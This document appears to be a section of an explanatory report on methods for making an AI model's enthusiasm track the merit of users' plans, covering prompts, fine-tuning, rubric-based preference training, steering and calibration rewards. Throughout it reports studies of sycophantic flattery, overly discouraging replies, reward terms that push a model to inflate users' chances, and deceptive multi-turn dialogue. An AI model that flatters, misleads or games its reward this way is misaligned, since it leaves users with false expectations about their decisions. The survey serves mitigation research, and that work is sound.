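If an assistant's tone doesn't fit people's plans, a developer can change its instructions, its training or its internal state. Most of these methods make the assistant less positive about everything. That lowers mean inflation but doesn't necessarily raise the slope, so the assistant may still sound much the same about good cafés and bad ones. Researchers have tested these methods almost entirely on sycophancy, so the evidence about enthusiasm is indirect.

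Warning users about the assistant may not be enough, though it would be easier than changing the assistant. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which warning labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic model without reliably reducing its influence on them.

### Instructions in a prompt

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the system prompt or to the user's message. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the developer can undo it by deleting the sentence. Companies rely on this method even where mistakes are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, names its system prompt as one of two ways it shapes how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm.

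Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several instructions on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Without any, the model explicitly endorsed or criticised what the user was doing in 11.5% of its replies to general requests for advice. Adding "Be critical." raised this to 25.3%. When users said they meant to do something harmful, the same instruction raised the rate from 15.7% to 51.1%. But with the added instructions, the model also often failed to engage with the message at all, for example by correcting the user's grammar instead.

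*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately across six models and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked much better. This brought sycophancy close to zero, and the models still responded to real evidence. For the café, the instruction could be "Before you reply, consider how you would sound if she hoped you would talk her out of it."

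To reduce sycophancy, a prompt can also have the model apply the stranger test by rewriting the user's message in the third person and then responding to the rewritten version. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included this method in their comparison, but a model they had trained was less sycophantic.

Prompts tend to change the assistant's whole manner. In the *FIGS* tests, for example, the accuracy prompt made most of the models colder. An instruction like "Be less excited about weak plans" is closer to what the developer wants, but it works only if the model can recognise a weak plan.

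### Fine-tuning on rewritten replies

Fine-tuning a model on replies rewritten in the desired tone changes its weights. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their warm and cold models this way, and the warm ones made more factual errors.

Training a model on replies that all have the same tone teaches it to use that tone with everybody. To teach a fitted tone, a developer would have to make the tone of each reply depend on whether the plan is sound. She could take 2,000 sound budgets, plant a flaw in half of them, and have an editor write excited replies to the sound ones and sober replies to the flawed ones. She should also include replies that are excited about the work but advise against the plan, because models have probably seen few of those. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

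The example replies may matter more than the later preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three open models through every major stage of training and found that sycophancy was usually well established by the time they had learned to imitate example replies. This agrees with what Yao and colleagues found when users objected to correct answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* also identified patterns of internal activity associated with sycophancy and used them to score the training data. A developer could score example replies for enthusiasm in the same way, then remove those that are enthusiastic about weak plans.

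### Preference training with a rubric

When the rater in preference training is a model, the developer gives it a rubric, a written standard for deciding which reply is better. For tone, the most useful pairs would make the same claims in different tones. Suppose the assistant expects the café to fail. One reply could be:

> Oh, a café!! I think it will probably fail, because you need 90 customers a day and the street is quiet in winter. Let's look at the rent!

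The other could be:

> Thanks for sending the budget. I think it will probably fail, because you need 90 customers a day and the street is quiet in winter. Let's look at the rent.

If the developer wants tone to track merit, the rubric should give the higher score to the second reply here, and to the excited reply when the plan is strong. If every plan used in training were weak, the model could get a perfect score by sounding sober about everything. If she wants an even tone, the rubric should give the higher score to the even reply whatever the plan.

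The rubric also has to distinguish the verdict from the tone, because a rater told to "reward replies that are honest about weak plans" may simply reward gloomy replies.

### Anthropic's guidance study

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance is the fullest public account of training an assistant to give franker advice. It covers the roughly 38,000 requests mentioned earlier, from a sample of 1 million Claude conversations in March and April.

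An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. Because it combined all four criteria, the results don't show how often the problem was excessive praise. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

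The sycophancy rates were 9% overall, 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Relationships came up much more often than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations, so Anthropic concentrated on them. Outside relationships, the rate works out at about 7%.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. People also pushed back more often about relationships (21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas). This extra pushback can explain very little of the high sycophancy rate in those conversations, though Anthropic treated it as one of the causes. If pushback adds 9 percentage points wherever it occurs, 6 points more pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. Most of the difference must come from something else, perhaps from Claude hearing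 only one side of a quarrel, as the café owner's assistant does.

To change this behaviour, the researchers collected the ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and wrote invented relationship scenarios around them. Claude then wrote pairs of responses, which a separate copy of Claude graded against its constitution. Training presumably favoured the better response, though Anthropic doesn't describe that step.

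The test of the new models was deliberately difficult. It used real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. The new model had to continue part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude tries to stay consistent, so a sycophantic beginning makes a frank continuation harder.

Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Sycophancy also fell across the other kinds of guidance, and Claude Mythos Preview improved too. In one conversation, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have enough information to judge.

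Anthropic's researchers say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things change between versions. The improvement on topics other than relationships might mean that the training generalised, or that some other change made Opus 4.7 less sycophantic about everything. Training the same model with and without the invented scenarios would help distinguish between these explanations.

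The choice of test conversations may also have made the new models look better than they were. Earlier models had failed on all of them, so a new model with different weaknesses would do better here even if it were no better overall. And because the earlier models had been too agreeable in every conversation, a model that discouraged everybody could have done very well.

### A cooler successor

Something like this may have happened to a small degree in a later model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June, describes an audit in which one model probed Sonnet 5 in about 2,900 sessions and another scored its behaviour. The scores included sycophancy (excessive praise or validation of bad ideas) and "wet blanket" behaviour (an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone).

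Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to dampen users' enthusiasm, and Anthropic says the two changes may be linked. Early users inside the company noticed a cooler, more reserved tone in personal conversations, and outside testers also mentioned coolness. The model's warmth score didn't improve.

This resembles the trade-off between flattery and harshness in Anthropic's steering experiments, but in a released product. But the increase was small, and the system card doesn't establish its cause. Publishing both scores is a step towards a two-sided test, though the averages don't show whether Sonnet 5 was discouraging people with good plans or people with bad ones.

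### Letting other people veto the reply

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried preference training without human ratings or correct answers. If a user wants an AI to write their conference reviews, for example, the model lists people the decision would affect, such as the researchers who submitted the papers. It then produces ten replies, some from those people's points of view. A fixed copy of the model plays the user and each of these people, and can veto a reply. Training favours replies that nobody vetoes over the rest.

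In disputes where Reddit readers had judged the user to be wrong, the method cut how often the model sided with the user from 75% to 34%. On general advice, it reduced the gap between the model and human advisers from 17.8 percentage points to 8.0. The trained model was sometimes too critical of users who had done nothing wrong. Some models also began replying as if they were one of the affected people, describing their own hurt feelings, and fixing this took an extra round of training.

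The method would need some changes to work for plans. Someone who opens a café risks her own savings, so the most useful person to simulate might be the owner herself two years later. The simulated people also respond only to whether a reply endorses or criticises the user, so a gushing rejection would count the same as a calm one.

The researchers also trained a version to be neutral, which shows the risk of removing only the most obvious approval. When users announced harmful intentions, this version took an explicit position in 0.6% of its replies, but it kept comforting them. It told a user who had cheated on his girlfriend, "Your feelings are valid", and that tough times don't define "your worth as a person".

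An assistant trained not to write "Oh, a café!!" could start writing "It takes real courage to consider this" instead. Vennemeyer and colleagues' SyPr score wouldn't prevent every such substitution if used as the reward, because it doesn't count validation that isn't praise. It also wouldn't keep the model's tone from becoming flat.

### Steering the internal state

Steering a model while it writes requires no training. Anthropic's emotion vectors affect word choice quite directly. The "sad" vector, for instance, makes exclamation marks and the word "excited" less likely. But subtracting the vectors for positive emotions made Claude harsher as well as less sycophantic.

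A constant push moves the tone in the same direction for every plan, so it is better suited to correcting mean inflation than to raising the slope. A fitted tone would need a push that varies with the plan. The model may already have some of the information this requires. When Anthropic's researchers varied only the dose in "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", the activity of the emotion vectors changed. A developer could check whether their activity also differs between a plan that risks $800 and one that risks $80,000.

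Steering the model's assumptions about the user may be better than steering its emotions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe earlier work that reduced sycophancy by steering along directions that represent assumptions, such as that the user wants validation. Steering requires access to the model's internals whenever it runs, so a business that only rents an assistant can't use this method.

*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) applied the push during fine-tuning and then removed it. Adding a selected internal feature made the finished model less sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model more sycophantic. If the feature promotes sycophancy, adding it during training leaves the model with less to learn from sycophantic examples. The method worked only within a range of strengths. Stronger pushes could make the model's writing worse, and they didn't always work better than pushes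 in random directions.

### Rewarding what a reader infers

All of these methods need someone to decide which tone suits which plan. A developer could instead reward the assistant for leaving readers with accurate expectations. A reader sees the reply and estimates the chance p that the plan will succeed. The outcome o is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the reward is minus the squared error:

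$$R = -(p - o)^2$$

If the true chance of success is q, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

This is highest when the reader's estimate equals the true chance. The second term is the unavoidable cost of not knowing the future.

Suppose a café has a 30% chance of success, and readers of the excited, even and flat replies put its chances at 70%, 30% and 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

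| Reply | Reader's estimate | Reward if it succeeds | Reward if it fails | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.37 |
| Even | 30% | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Flat | 10% | −0.81 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

Training would favour the even reply for a café with a 30% chance of success. At 70%, the same three replies would have average rewards of −0.21, −0.37 and −0.57, and training would favour the excited one. A single outcome can mislead, since the excited reply gets the best reward whenever the 30% café succeeds. Over 100 similar cafés, luck would rarely change which reply has the best average reward.

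The reward also discourages a uniform tone. Suppose half of all plans have a 10% chance of success and half have a 50% chance. An assistant that leads readers to estimate 30% every time gets an average reward of −0.21, while one that leads them to the correct estimate for each plan gets −0.17.

The outcomes used in training should come from old plans, not from the assistant's current users, whose decisions its replies can affect. If a flat reply persuades someone to give up her café, and the developer records the café as a failure, the reply will look like an accurate forecast. Training would then reward the assistant for talking people out of their plans.

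### Where the idea comes from

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, developed this kind of reward for factual confidence. Their example of the risk is a doctor who reads a confident but wrong AI-written note and chooses the wrong treatment. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make well-calibrated forecasts. Of the answers a reader gives a 40% chance, about 40% should be right.

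Llama 2 7B was trained in two stages. In the first, it wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarised them, expressing more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Llama then learned to imitate these summaries. In the second stage, Llama wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to answer a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer.

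Human readers, told to ignore what they already knew, made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained for factual accuracy alone. Their answers were about as accurate, if not more so. With simulated readers, the benefit carried over to science questions and biographies, which weren't part of the training.

The squared-error version has the practical advantage that its penalty never exceeds 1, while the logarithm becomes infinitely negative if the reader gives the truth zero probability. But the choice can also affect what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict real events with five different scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities in theory. The model trained with squared error was best at distinguishing events that happened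 from events that didn't, while the one trained with the logarithm had the lowest calibration error.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also used squared error, but applied it to the confidence that the model states as a number. That wouldn't correct tone, because a reply could state "30%" and surround it with exclamation marks without losing any reward for it.

The closest work to tone is *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). One model answered trivia questions, and a second model decided whether to accept each answer. Before the second model saw a reply, the researchers replaced the answer with a placeholder, so the model had to judge the reply mainly by its phrasing. Training favoured replies that led the second model to accept correct answers or reject wrong ones, and treated accepting a wrong answer as the worst result.

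In a test with five people, the number of wrong answers they accepted fell from 32 to 17 after training, while the number of correct answers they accepted hardly changed (from 31 to 30). The model learned to hedge more and to say that it didn't know. It also became ruder when it was right. When asked the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

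*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) edits a model's replies without changing the model. The method estimates the range of confidence that different readers would infer from a reply, corrects the average using past accuracy, and looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected level. Another model then rewrites the reply using those phrases. A developer could build a similar list for tone, recording what chance of success readers infer from "Oh, a café!!" and from "Thanks for sending the budget."

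### What nobody has tested for tone

This work deals with how sure a model sounds about facts or forecasts. None of it involved training how excited a model sounds about a user's plan, and there are good reasons to doubt that the method would work for that without changes.

Exclamation marks may affect simulated readers less than they affect people. If a reply gives the café a 30% chance, a simulated reader can copy that number and ignore everything else. The assistant would then get a high reward even if the same reply led a real café owner to believe the chance was 60%. Hiding that verdict from the simulated reader, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues hid the answers, would force it to rely on tone. The developer would still have to check the simulated reader's estimates against those of real people.

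She also has to decide how much the simulated reader knows about the assistant. Someone who knows that an assistant is effusive can discount its enthusiasm, but a new user may take it at face value. If the simulated reader keeps learning during training, it could get used to a tone that still misleads new users. If it doesn't learn, the assistant may find phrases that work only on that reader. Band and colleagues limited the second problem by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point.

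Finally, a café's outcome involves a lot of luck, unlike the known answer to a trivia question. Training on such noisy outcomes is still possible, since Turtel and colleagues' models learned from real events, but the developer would need thousands of old plans with reliable records of what happened.

### Long conversations and user ratings

A tone that fits in the first reply may not last, because the café owner can argue, add hopeful details and return to the subject for weeks. Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when people pushed back. But according to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 kept its desirable character traits in very long conversations substantially better than Sonnet 4.6 did.

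Training on whole conversations may help. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one model describe a house to another, among other tasks, and measured after each message how far the listener's beliefs were from the truth. Training against deception over whole conversations reduced it by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The same approach could detect an assistant that gradually makes the café owner too hopeful without ever making a false statement.

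But an assistant that has learned to resist pressure might also ignore good news. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses its ability to correct itself. When the model has room to reason, sycophancy can be suppressed without losing that ability. So the developer should let the assistant reply at full length, and train it both on owners who only insist and on owners who bring new evidence, such as an office that will buy 60 lunches a day.

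Users' ratings can undo all of this, as they may have done in the GPT-4o update. Suppose the developer adds a small bonus to the reader-based reward because users are happier when they think their chances are better:

$$R = -(p-o)^2 + wp$$

The average reward is now highest at p = q + w/2. If w is 0.2, the assistant does best by making a café with a 30% chance look like one with a 40% chance, and it inflates the chances of most other plans by the same 10 points. It is now the biased adviser of cheap-talk theory, with b equal to 0.1. Real users may eventually learn to discount its enthusiasm, but a simulated reader that never learns would keep rewarding it. The developer would have to repeat the two-sided test after every update that uses ratings, even one meant only to improve the formatting.
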